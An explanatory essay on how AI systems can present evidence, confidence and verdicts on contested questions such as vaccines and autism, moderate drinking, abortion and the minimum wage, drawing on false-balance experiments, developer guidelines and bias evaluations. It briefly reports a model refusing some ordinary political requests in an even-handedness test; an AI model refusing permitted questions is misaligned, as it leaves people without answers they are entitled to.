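# How AI systems should present evidence and explanations for contested conclusions

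## Contested conclusions and the parts of an answer

When an AI system answers a question on which people disagree, it has to choose which evidence to present, in what order, and how confident to sound. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) study how those choices affect what readers believe. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write an answer to almost any question. Many also use retrieval, searching the web or a collection of documents for sources to draw on as they answer. Without retrieval, a model relies only on what it learned in training and may cite sources that do not exist.

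Many people read such answers. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 20% use AI tools or chatbots at least weekly for health information, up from 13% two years earlier. About 56% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot is true or false.

A contested conclusion is one that a substantial number of informed people, or a large part of the public, reject or doubt. Such a conclusion can still be close to certain. Several research teams use narrower definitions. *Think Again!* (2025), a study of the opinions that language models express, chose topics that lack a clear objective answer and on which large groups disagree. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) defines "no-consensus" questions as those with several valid answers on which people are likely to disagree. Both definitions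 exclude the question of whether vaccines cause autism, which has an answer that millions of people doubt. Questions like this should be included because a reader can come away from them with a false belief.

### Four kinds of contest

In the vaccine case, experts agree but much of the public does not. KFF found that 26% of US adults think it is definitely or probably true that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Only 4% say this is definitely true and only a third say it is definitely false, so the typical doubter is unsure and may well be open to evidence. A companion release, KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider* (2026), reports that 35% of people who use chatbots weekly for health information believe the claim, compared with 20% of those who never use them for that purpose. The gap remains after controlling for age, education and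 party, but a survey cannot show whether chatbots encourage the belief or doubters seek out chatbots.

Official bodies do not always agree with the experts. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that the American Medical Association responded by pointing to decades of studies that show no link, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America blamed politics for the change. When adults were asked which statement was closer to their view, 52% chose "no link", 30% chose the CDC's new wording and 18% were unsure. An AI system that always repeated the official position would have changed its answer that month.

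Experts themselves disagree about the health effects of moderate drinking. Movendi International, which campaigns against alcohol harm, acknowledges in *U.S. Dietary Guidelines Retreat on Alcohol* (2026) that two major evidence reviews reached different conclusions, and that the one by the US National Academies linked moderate drinking to lower mortality.

People who disagree about abortion largely agree on the facts but differ in their values. Two people can agree on how the procedure works, how safe it is and how a fetus develops, and still disagree about what the fetus is owed and what claim a woman has over her own body. Some factual questions remain open, such as when a fetus can first feel pain, but settling them would not resolve most of the disagreement.

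In the remaining case, the system itself disagrees with the experts. Suppose a model reads all the trials behind a treatment guideline, finds that the panel counted one large trial twice, and concludes that the benefit is half what the guideline states. Anthropic wants its Claude models to speak up in such a case. In the document that sets out their values, it asks for confidence that fits the evidence even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and for disagreement with experts when there is good reason for it.

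These cases call for different answers. The evidence on vaccines strongly favours one position, so a good answer plainly states its verdict (the system's own statement of which conclusion is right or more likely) and then addresses whatever made the reader doubt it. Giving the two positions similar room would be false balance. On moderate drinking, a flat verdict would misrepresent what is known. The answer should explain that the reviews differ, why they differ, and which way the system leans, if at all.

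An overall verdict on abortion would put the system's values in place of the reader's. The system can instead state the facts firmly and show which conclusions follow from which moral premises. Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", but the two cases differ. A system can give a probability for each rival empirical view, which readers would want to know. Moral views are harder to rate that way, although Anthropic also asks Claude to try for calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions, so the distinction is not sharp.

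When the system disagrees with expert opinion, it must show the reader both views and the step at which they diverge. A reader who sees only the system's view misses an important reason to doubt it, and one who sees only the guideline's view doesn't learn about the double count. Merely stating that the system disagrees is not much better, because a reader who cannot look at the two trial entries has good reason to side with the panel.

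Researchers who build tests for language models have drawn some of these distinctions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) separates policy proposals that depend on individual values from those on which experts have reached a stable consensus. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) applies different criteria to "consensus" and "pluralism" issues, and one of its checks on consensus issues is for answers that look neutral but mislead in substance. Its consensus category is too coarse because it includes scientific conclusions, legal principles and "universal ethics", and a study can overturn a scientific conclusion in a way that it cannot overturn a law. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) goes further and lists both abortion and the human cause of climate change as "opinion-based topics". A system that handled both alike would either hedge about the human cause of climate change or lecture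 about abortion.

How a question is contested can also vary by place and over time. *Think Again!* notes that gun control divides Americans far more than Europeans. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) cites the vaccine debate as a topic that moved from perceived scientific consensus into political contest. The public debate about vaccines changed while the expert debate did not, so a system that judged the kind of dispute by how much people argue about it would get it wrong.

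### A mixed case: the minimum wage

The minimum wage fits none of the four neatly. Economists disagree about how many jobs a given rise would cost, and people who accept the same number disagree about whether the rise is worth it. An invented case with round figures shows how the two disputes interact. A rise gives 1,000 workers an extra $2,000 a year each, and *J* other workers lose jobs that paid $20,000 a year. Someone who counts a dollar lost with a job as heavily as *w* dollars gained in pay will favour the rise when

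1,000 × 2,000 > *w* × *J* × 20,000, which is to say when *w* × *J* < 100.

The empirical dispute is about *J* and the value dispute is about *w*, but the conclusion depends only on their product. If two estimates of the job losses are 20 and 50, a person with *w* = 1 favours the rise on either estimate, and a person with *w* = 6 opposes it on either. For a person with *w* = 3, the conclusion depends on the estimate, because the product is 60 with the lower one and 150 with the higher. "It depends on your values" is therefore a poor answer for the third person, and a careful review of the job estimates would not change the other two people's conclusions.

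A better answer gives a range for *J* with a stated confidence, takes no position on *w*, and shows at which values the conclusion changes. The four kinds therefore apply best to the individual claims within a question, and only loosely to the question as a whole. Even this does not completely separate facts from values, because choosing what goes into the inequality (working hours, prices, child poverty, the profits of small shops) reflects a view of what matters.

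### The parts of an answer

An answer to a contested question has up to six parts, and a designer can change one while keeping the others at least roughly fixed.

| Part | In an answer on the MMR vaccine and autism | A change to this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The vaccine does not cause autism | Leave it out, so that the reader draws the conclusion |
| Evidence | Autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children | Describe ten studies instead of three |
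| Reasoning | If the vaccine caused autism, vaccinated children would have it more often, and they do not | Spell out the step, or leave it for the reader to supply |
| Stated confidence | "Almost certain" | Give a percentage in place of words |
| Sources | The names of the studies and medical bodies, with links | Link to the studies themselves instead of to a summary |
| Means of objecting | A way to dispute a study or a step and have the answer reconsidered | Offer it beside each claim, or only at the end |

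Experiments need to test the parts of an answer separately, because changing several at once makes it unclear which one caused the effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people solve visual puzzles in stages, showing them the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. The answer raised their accuracy, while the explanation raised only their confidence. Had participants seen both together, researchers might have credited the explanation with the gain in accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes explanations of why the verdict is right from explanations of why the system is uncertain. Participants judged either kind more helpful than no explanation, though some found the explanation of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

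The parts of an answer cannot be fully separated. A statement of confidence has to be about a particular verdict. One-sided evidence also conveys a verdict even when the answer doesn't state one, so leaving out the verdict does not by itself make an answer neutral.

### How to judge a presentation

The most important outcome is whether the reader's final belief is accurate. To study how a presentation affects that accuracy, researchers usually borrow a set-up from older work on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this set-up, in which an adviser offers an answer and a "judge" decides what to do with it. Researchers replace the adviser with an AI system. Because they know the right answers, they can sort every response by whether it is correct.

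Reliance is how often a person follows the system's answer. Overreliance is the share of the system's wrong answers that the person follows, and agreement with correct answers is the share of its right answers that the person accepts. Error recovery is how often the person reaches the right answer when the system is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, overreliance and error recovery add up to 100%. With more options they can add up to less, because a person can reject the system's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

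Studies define overreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect advice, consistent with the definition above. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person first answers correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This narrower definition isolates the harm the advice caused, but it requires a first answer, which people who consult a chatbot often don't have. Because the definitions differ, figures from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable.

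Any of these numbers can mislead on its own. As *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out, a user who rejects every answer has the lowest possible rate of false trust but learns nothing from the system. Real users err in both directions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants failed to trust the AI in half of the cases where it was right and trusted it in a third of the cases where it was wrong.

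A hypothetical example shows how the measures can diverge. A reader answers ten multiple-choice questions with help from a system that gets six right and four wrong. In one version the system gives only its answers, and in the other it adds a fluent paragraph of explanation to each.

| | Bare answers | Fluent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 6) | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 4) | 1 | 3 |
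| Wrong answers replaced with the right one (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answers replaced with another wrong one (of 4) | 1 | 0 |
| All answers followed (of 10) | 5 | 8 |
| Reader right in the end (of 10) | 6 | 6 |
| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Reliance and trust go up with the explanations, error recovery falls from a half to a quarter, and the reader ends up no better informed. The arithmetic behind the tie is simple. If the system is right with frequency *p*, and the reader has an agreement rate *a* on its right answers and a recovery rate *r* on its wrong ones, then

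final accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

The two versions do equally well at *p* = 0.6. If the rates stayed the same, the version with explanations would do better with a system that was right nine times in ten, 78% to 65%, and worse with one that was right three times in ten, 43% to 55%. More agreement helps when the system is usually right, but on contested questions *p* is often unknown.

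The pattern is possible but far from inevitable. Cohen and colleagues found something like it on visual puzzles, using an AI that was right on six items in ten. When a language model supplied explanations, agreement was 84% and recovery only 16%, although the differences between presentations were not statistically significant. On verbal reasoning questions from a law school admission test, agreement and recovery were both highest with such explanations, at 89% and 48%.

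Ratings of trust and satisfaction help predict whether people will return to a system, but they are weak evidence of its accuracy. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judged chains of reasoning, some with deliberate flaws. Those who missed a flaw reported about as much trust as people who read flawless reasoning (3.12 versus 3.23), while those who noticed it reported less (1.99). A high trust rating may therefore mean either that the reasoning was sound or that readers missed a flaw.

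All the measures except the ratings and the overall rate of reliance need an answer key, which is why so many experiments use puzzles and exam questions. The vaccine question has a key. For moderate drinking, experimenters can at best check whether a reader's confidence fits the present evidence, and for abortion they can score only the factual beliefs behind a reader's position. The system that disagrees with the experts is the hardest case, because the key usually comes from the experts. If the system is right that a trial was counted twice, an experiment that uses the experts' answer as its key will record a reader who rightly follows the system as overreliant.

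## Balance between sides and the weight of evidence

Even an answer without a verdict has to give each position some space, and readers draw conclusions from how much each one gets. Journalists faced this problem long before AI developers did, so most experiments on it use news reports or expert comments.

### Equal time, due weight and weight-of-evidence statements

Equal time gives each position the same space, as when a broadcaster invites one guest from each side. Proportional coverage gives each position space according to its standing. Wikipedia's version of this rule, "due weight", requires editors to cover the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, regardless of their popularity with the public. A weight-of-evidence statement is a sentence or figure showing where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies, and a writer can add one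 however the space is divided.

These rules can give very different results. A University of Chicago panel of economists considered whether a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy standards for cars. Of those who gave a view, 93% agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. In a 400-word answer, equal time would give the dissenters 200 words, while strict proportion would give them eight, too few to make an argument. If the answer instead states the weight of evidence, here that 93% agreed, it can explain the objection at whatever length the objection needs.

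Word counts are a crude measure of balance. A parent who worries that the MMR vaccine causes autism needs an answer that is mostly about that claim, including what researchers found when they tested it. Such an answer does not create false balance, because it does not support the claim.

### Experiments on false balance

The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR both recommend weight-of-evidence reporting. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether exact figures keep two opposing quotations from swaying readers. Across three experiments, about 800 participants estimated the overall review scores of ten films from a table showing the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for each. Critics liked five of the films and had mixed views of the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most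 positive review and one from the most negative.

People who read these excerpts distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films than people who saw only the table. The effect was small in raw points. In the first experiment, acclaimed films averaged 88.4 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90.0 without. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in the first two experiments and about 0.6 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it.

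Koehler's next study used the Chicago economists' responses. Each of 402 participants saw one of four statements with the panel's percentages, and some also saw a comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. The panel had largely agreed on two of the statements, including the one on the carbon tax, and split on the other two. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. On the two consensus statements, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists and were less inclined to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On the divided statements, the comments barely changed perceived agreement. Showing the percentages after the comments instead of before them made no difference to perceived agreement.

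Participants could calculate the answer to one of the questions, which was how likely two economists picked at random from the panel were to share an opinion. For the carbon tax, the probability is roughly 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or 87%, and for the minimum wage it is about 35%. Reading two comments doesn't change these probabilities, but it still narrowed the difference between participants' answers on the consensus statements and the divided ones. It is therefore hard to defend the shift as a sensible response to what the comments said.

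*The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* argues that ordinary news readers may be reasoning well when they reach a false conclusion, because a report of disagreement is evidence about the evidence, and often the only such evidence a lay reader has. Koehler's participants had better evidence than that and still misjudged. He suggests several possible reasons. Readers may fail to allow for the dissenter having been chosen because he dissents, two opposing comments may suggest an even split, or seeing conflict may make people less sure of everything. His experiments did not settle which of these explains the error.

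Later studies found the same effect on other subjects. Han, Snook and Day (2024), in *Not every story has two sides*, gave 254 people a statement about a police interrogation tactic and varied whether experts largely agreed about it. Opposing arguments lowered perceived consensus, especially when the real consensus was high. In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?* (2026), 307 people read that nearly 90% of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Three comments from an expert on each side still lowered perceived consensus, and a warning about "fake debate" tactics did little to prevent this.

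Weight-of-evidence statements help. Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change and found that contrarian views reduced perceived expert consensus, with or without a consensus view alongside them and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such reduction, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific position. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022), Rapp, who also studies memory, explains that people tend to believe what they can easily recall, so a claim they saw in a balanced report may seem believable when they see it again.

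Koehler's results and Imundo and Rapp's can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler found that readers judged expert opinion less well when they saw opposing comments with the figures than when they saw the figures alone. Imundo and Rapp found that readers judged it better when a statement followed the contrarian views than when none did. If both findings hold, readers would judge expert opinion best from the statement alone, less well from the statement with two opposing quotations, and worst from the quotations alone.

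Adding more voices on the stronger side has worked less well. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people, mostly students, a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Either three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, or five faced one. Across three experiments, the researchers found no reliable sign that the five-to-one line-up reduced the deniers' damage to people's attitudes or their intention to get vaccinated. The experiments tested headcount more than proportional coverage, because the deniers' case was presented as fully with one denier as with three. In the first two experiments only one person on each side spoke, and in the third the speakers on each side divided the same set of arguments among themselves.

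Rebutting the denier's claims worked best in these discussions. In the third experiment, a rebuttal had an effect of 0.154 on confidence in the vaccine, compared with 0.022 for a warning about false balance given beforehand (both in partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation that a factor accounts for). The warning helped somewhat here, unlike in the body-language study, which measured perceived consensus instead of vaccination attitudes.

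None of these experiments had an AI system write the balanced text, so the lessons for AI answers are inferences. The safest inferences seem to be that a system should say where expert opinion lies, answer the contrary claim directly, and avoid quoting a lone dissenter just to look fair. If it does quote one, it should not assume that giving the accurate percentage of experts who agree will cancel the quote's effect on readers.

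### What developers and governments require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines on how their models should handle contested topics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directs models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, models should generally set out laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, although they should plainly call genocide and slavery wrong. Where a topic has several significant views, they should give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

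The proportionality rule resembles Wikipedia's, but it combines acceptance and evidence, which can differ. Public acceptance of the claim that MMR causes autism is far higher than the evidence warrants, as KFF's survey showed. The claim therefore gets a good share of the answer if "acceptance" means acceptance by the public, but almost none if it means acceptance by experts. Even expert acceptance can differ from the evidence, for example when a guideline panel has counted a trial twice.

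Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, treats balance as a matter of honesty. It lists selective emphasis and misleading implication as forms of deception, so a falsely balanced answer could be deceptive even if every sentence in it were true. Deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy count as "epistemic cowardice". Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views and should encourage people to reason for themselves. On political topics, Claude should by default give balanced information, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, use neutral terms and not volunteer political opinions. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

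In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy, scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, a judgement that is itself contested.

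OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all want models to be accurate on factual questions and not to push partisan views. But they leave the model to decide which questions are factual, and people often disagree about that. Two models could cite the same rules, one to give a verdict on whether humans are causing climate change and the other to lay out perspectives on it. The rules also give little guidance on when a model should offer an opinion. Anthropic discourages unsolicited political opinions, but many users ask Claude for its opinion outright, and it then has to weigh frankness against its influence on them.

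### How developers measure even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts. Researchers send a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of Republican policy. A second model then grades the pair of answers on three criteria:

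- **Even-handedness:** whether the two answers are similarly helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether each answer acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines either request.

The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top four are too close to rank. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, the highest share, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. These scores date from November 2025, and developers have since released newer models.

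Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which is a reason to suspect bias because two of the models being graded are Claude models. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The scores are therefore fairly consistent, but both models could be missing the same problems.

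A high score for even-handedness also doesn't show that either answer is accurate, because even-handedness depends only on how the two answers compare with each other. A model that supports both healthcare essays with an invented study treats the two sides alike. A model also does this if it writes three confident paragraphs on why a minimum wage rise will eliminate many jobs, and three more on why it will eliminate none.

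An accurate model can also lose marks. If one user asks for research showing that vaccines cause autism and another asks for research showing that they don't, honest answers will offer much stronger evidence to the second user, and a grader who looks for similar strength will score the pair as uneven. The perspectives criterion also rewards words like "however" whether or not the evidence warrants them. Paired prompts suit disputes over values, where both sides can have a reasonable case, but factual disputes need a separate test of accuracy.

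OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* defines several axes of bias, three of which concern balance: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one perspective selectively, and refusing political questions without a valid reason. Coverage counts as selective only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user has not asked for one side, so a model that declines to make a case for the flat Earth is not marked as biased. But somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate before the measurement starts, and a grader who decides wrongly will mark an accurate answer as biased or a falsely balanced one as fair.

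In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a broader set of tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Such tests can show whether a model follows the rule about proportionate attention as the graders understand it, but it would take an experiment on readers to show whether the rule leaves them better informed.

### The argument for stating a verdict

The case for stating a verdict when the evidence is strong runs roughly like this:

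1. On some contested questions, the evidence strongly favours one answer.
2. The system can tell which questions these are, and its verdicts on them are nearly always right.
3. Many readers cannot weigh the evidence themselves, so they infer the state of it from the way an answer presents it.
4. More of these readers end up with a true belief if the answer states the verdict than if it leaves the verdict out.
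5. Stating a verdict with its reasons does readers no wrong that outweighs this gain.

Therefore, on these questions, the system should state its verdict.

The vaccine question is enough to establish the first premise, and the experiments on false balance support the third. The fourth has less support than it appears to, because Koehler and his successors tested statements about where *experts* stand. Schmid and colleagues even use a definition of weight-of-evidence reporting under which journalists need not determine what is true. A system that reports "93% of the economists agreed" stays close to what the experiments tested, but adding "and they are right" goes beyond it. The addition goes only slightly beyond it when experts are nearly unanimous, since most readers who learn about the 93% will guess the verdict anyway. It goes further when the system has weighed the studies for itself.

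The obvious objection to the second premise is that the system may be wrong. It may have relied on a poor source or given a weak study too much credit. But leaving out the verdict does not avoid this risk, because proportional coverage also requires judging which position has more support, and a system that misjudges the evidence will get the proportions wrong. Only equal time avoids that judgement, apart from the choice of which positions to include, and it produces false balance. Still, a flat verdict that turns out to be wrong probably misleads people more than giving a position slightly too much space, which is a reason to state confidence honestly and reserve flat verdicts for very strong evidence.

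Another worry is that very many people use the same system. Suppose a million people want the answer to a yes-or-no question. If they are spread evenly over 100 independent advisers who are each right 95% of the time, about 50,000 of them get a wrong answer on a typical question, and the rest can correct them. If they all consult one system that is right 95% of the time, the long-run average is the same, but on one question in twenty all million people get the same wrong answer, which is much harder to notice because everyone believes it.

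Defenders of verdicts can reply that a system that presents settled questions as open will leave many of the same million readers in doubt, and on every settled question instead of one in twenty. Askell and Carlsmith take a middle course. They let Claude share views and call claims false, but they want it to bear its influence in mind and to prefer ways of answering that help people weigh evidence. This seems about right, because if an answer gives its reasons, one careful reader in the million may find the mistake and tell the others. That requires some readers to check the reasons and have somewhere to report what they find.

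Many readers won't look at the evidence and may defer to the verdict, and people in several of the experiments in the previous section followed AI answers that were wrong. Deference can still be reasonable. Askell and Carlsmith compare healthy dependence on AI with reliance on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is reasonable as long as people adjust their trust to the source's reliability. On contested questions, readers seldom find out whether the system was right, so they have little basis for adjusting their trust. Withholding the verdict would not solve this, because readers would then defer to whatever balance the answer seemed to strike between the sides. It would help more if the system said "almost certainly" about vaccines and "probably" about moderate drinking, and if those words matched how often it had been right when using them.

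OpenAI might object to the fifth premise, because the company treats forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda. But readers can still reject a verdict that comes with reasons, and on a factual question they can use those reasons in their own thinking. The argument fails at the first premise for abortion, because that dispute is mostly about values.

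### When the system disagrees with the experts

The rule is hardest to apply when the system's reading of the evidence conflicts with expert opinion. In the earlier invented example of a guideline whose panel counted one trial twice, a system with a good record might conclude that the true benefit is too small to justify the treatment.

An AI system with a good record can still be wrong most of the time when it disagrees with experts. Suppose that, on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, the system is right 95% of the time, the experts are right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the system will be right and the experts wrong on 19 (0.95 × 0.02 × 1,000), and the experts will be right and the system wrong on 49 (0.05 × 0.98 × 1,000). The system is therefore right in only 19 of the 68 disagreements, or about 28%.

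Shared mistakes make this worse. If the system learned from the experts' writing and makes the same mistakes as they do on 10 of the 1,000 questions, it is right in only 10 of the remaining 50 disagreements, or 20%. The figure would be higher for a system that had already taken the experts' record into account and disagreed only when it was very sure. The most useful record would be one of past disagreements. A system that had been right in 30 of 40 earlier disputes with expert panels would deserve to be taken seriously, while 95% accuracy on questions in general is much weaker evidence that a system is right when it disagrees with experts.

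With the 28% figure, the three possible answers compare as follows.

| What the system reports | If the experts are right (72%) | If the system is right (28%) |
|---|---|---|
| The consensus only | The reader is right | The reader is wrong and has no hint of the double count |
| Its own view only | The reader is wrong and has no hint that the panel disagrees | The reader is right |
| Both, with the reason for the gap | The reader can side with the panel or find the flaw in the system's argument | The reader can confirm the double count |

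Reporting only the consensus is the better of the two one-sided answers, but it would still hide the double count from every reader, including the few who could have told the panel about it. Under Anthropic's rules, it would also come close to deception by selective emphasis.

Reporting both lets a reader check evidence that neither track record contains. The reader can look up the two trial entries and see whether they share a registration number. Suppose a match is 20 times as likely when the system is right as when it is wrong. Finding a match then raises the odds that the system is right from 19:49 to 380:49, which is a rise in probability from 28% to 89%. A reader who finds two different trials can reject the system's conclusion and stay with the panel's.

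Reporting both also brings back the problem Koehler found, with the system as the dissenter. Giving the panel and the system paragraphs of equal standing would wrongly suggest that experts are evenly split. The answer should say that specialists overwhelmingly support the guideline, that the system's conclusion differs, and that the difference comes from one trial. Readers would then have an accurate picture of expert opinion, even if they ended up doubting the experts.

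"Its own view" is also ambiguous. As the system reads the trials, the benefit falls short. But if it accepts the 28% figure, its overall belief, after allowing for the panel's better record, is that the panel is probably right. It can honestly report that the trials, as it reads them, do not support the guideline, and that it would still put the chance of the guideline being wrong at only about three in ten until someone has checked the two entries. If it can check them itself, it should do so before answering.

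## Selecting, grading and citing the evidence

An AI system can say where the evidence points only after gathering it and judging its quality. To do this, it can follow a shorter version of the routine that medical guideline writers use. The system defines the exact question, searches for evidence on every side, grades each body of evidence, works out why sources conflict, and links each claim to the passage that supports it. The dispute over moderate drinking is a good test of this routine because two American reviews appeared within weeks of each other and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

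### Fixing the question and searching

To answer "Does moderate drinking shorten life?", a reviewer has to decide how much drinking is moderate, which people to compare the drinkers with, which deaths to count and whose lives are at issue. Changing one of these choices can reverse the answer. In 2018 the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide effort to measure causes of death and illness, concluded that the amount of alcohol that minimises harm to health is zero. As *The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages* recounts, the same group reported in 2022 that light to moderate drinking could bring a net benefit where heart disease is common, particularly among older adults. The group had added new data, but it had also begun to analyse different ages separately.

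A search for "heart benefits of red wine" will mostly find pages that describe benefits, and a search for "alcohol and cancer" will mostly find warnings. A system should run the searches that each side would choose, and look for reviews that weigh the evidence from both sides.

An AI system should also tell readers what the search left out. For its chapter on deaths from all causes, the National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) started from 17,404 articles and kept 34. Reviewers discarded 14,514 of the rest with the help of AI, so software already does much of the selecting. Readers of the finished review have little chance of noticing a good study that the software threw out. The search covered only January 2019 to September 2023, and the committee warns that this is not an overall review, since the evidence goes back more than 50 years.

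### Grading certainty

Most guideline panels grade evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating reflects how confident reviewers are that the true effect lies close to their estimate. They rate each outcome separately, across all the studies that measured it, so in one review they can rate certainty as high for a drug's effect on blood pressure and low for its effect on deaths.

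Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers follow people who chose for themselves whether to drink, traditionally start at low. Reviewers then move the evidence down one or two levels for any of five reasons:

- Risk of bias: the studies have flaws in design or conduct, such as unmeasured differences between drinkers and abstainers.
- Inconsistency: the studies find different effects and nobody can explain why.
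- Indirectness: the people, exposures or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: the range of plausible values is wide enough to include importantly different answers.
- Publication bias: there are signs that studies with unwelcome results never appeared.

Evidence can also move up if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have made it look smaller than it is. No trial has randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years, but the link between smoking and lung cancer is so strong, and the risk rises so steadily with the number of cigarettes, that observational studies can support high certainty.

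The National Academies committee gave "moderate certainty" to its main finding on alcohol, that moderate drinkers die at a lower rate than people who never drink. Its evidence table lists eight non-randomised studies, a "serious" risk of bias and no other serious problem. Lowering the rating one level for risk of bias gives "moderate" only if the studies started at "high". GRADE allows that starting point when reviewers use a detailed tool to compare each study with an ideal trial, but according to the guidance on that approach, most such studies should still drop about two levels because they aren't randomised. If the committee had started at "low" and made the same deduction, the rating would have been "very low".

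Both grades describe the same eight studies. If an AI system repeats "moderate certainty" without saying what kind of studies the grade is based on, the phrase sounds more exact than it is. The system would help readers more by adding that all the studies were observational and that the reviewers were concerned about bias in every one.

### Two reviews of moderate drinking

Congress requested the National Academies review to inform new dietary guidelines, and the Academies released it in December 2024. The committee defined moderate drinking as up to two US drinks (14 grams of alcohol each) a day for men and one for women. The eight studies had 572,421 participants in total and gave a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.87). If 100 of every 1,000 never-drinkers died during the studies, about 84 of every 1,000 comparable moderate drinkers would have died.

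In January 2025 a panel of six scientists published a draft report for a federal committee on underage drinking, *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study* (Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025). The panel concluded that the risk of dying from alcohol begins at low levels of drinking. They put the lifetime risk at 1 in 1,000 for people who have more than seven drinks a week, and at 1 in 100 for those who have more than nine.

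Many accounts attribute such conflicts to the comparison group. Some people stop drinking because they are ill, and a study that counts them as non-drinkers makes drinking look healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lifelong abstainers die during a study, as do 100 of 500 former drinkers, and moderate drinkers die at a rate of 10%. Compared with the abstainers, moderate drinkers have a risk ratio of 1.0. Compared with all 1,500 non-drinkers, whose death rate is 13.3%, they have a ratio of 0.75, so drinking appears to lower the risk of death. *Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data* cites a 2024 finding that over 70% of reviews of alcohol and mortality were open to this bias.

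The popular explanation does not account for this conflict, because both teams compared drinkers with people who had never drunk. An AI system that relied on general knowledge of the field could easily give that explanation and be wrong, because only the methods sections of the two documents rule it out.

The choice of participants may still have distorted the 0.84. *Why Do Only Some Cohort Studies Find Health Benefits* (2024) pooled 107 studies and separated out those that recruited people at an average age of 55 or younger, followed them past 55, and kept former and occasional drinkers out of the abstainer group. Low-volume drinkers had a risk ratio of 0.98 (0.87 to 1.11) in these studies, compared with 0.84 in the rest. Age matters because people who die from drinking at 50 are missing from a study that recruits 70-year-olds. The National Academies excluded former drinkers, but at least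 two of its eight studies recruited only older adults.

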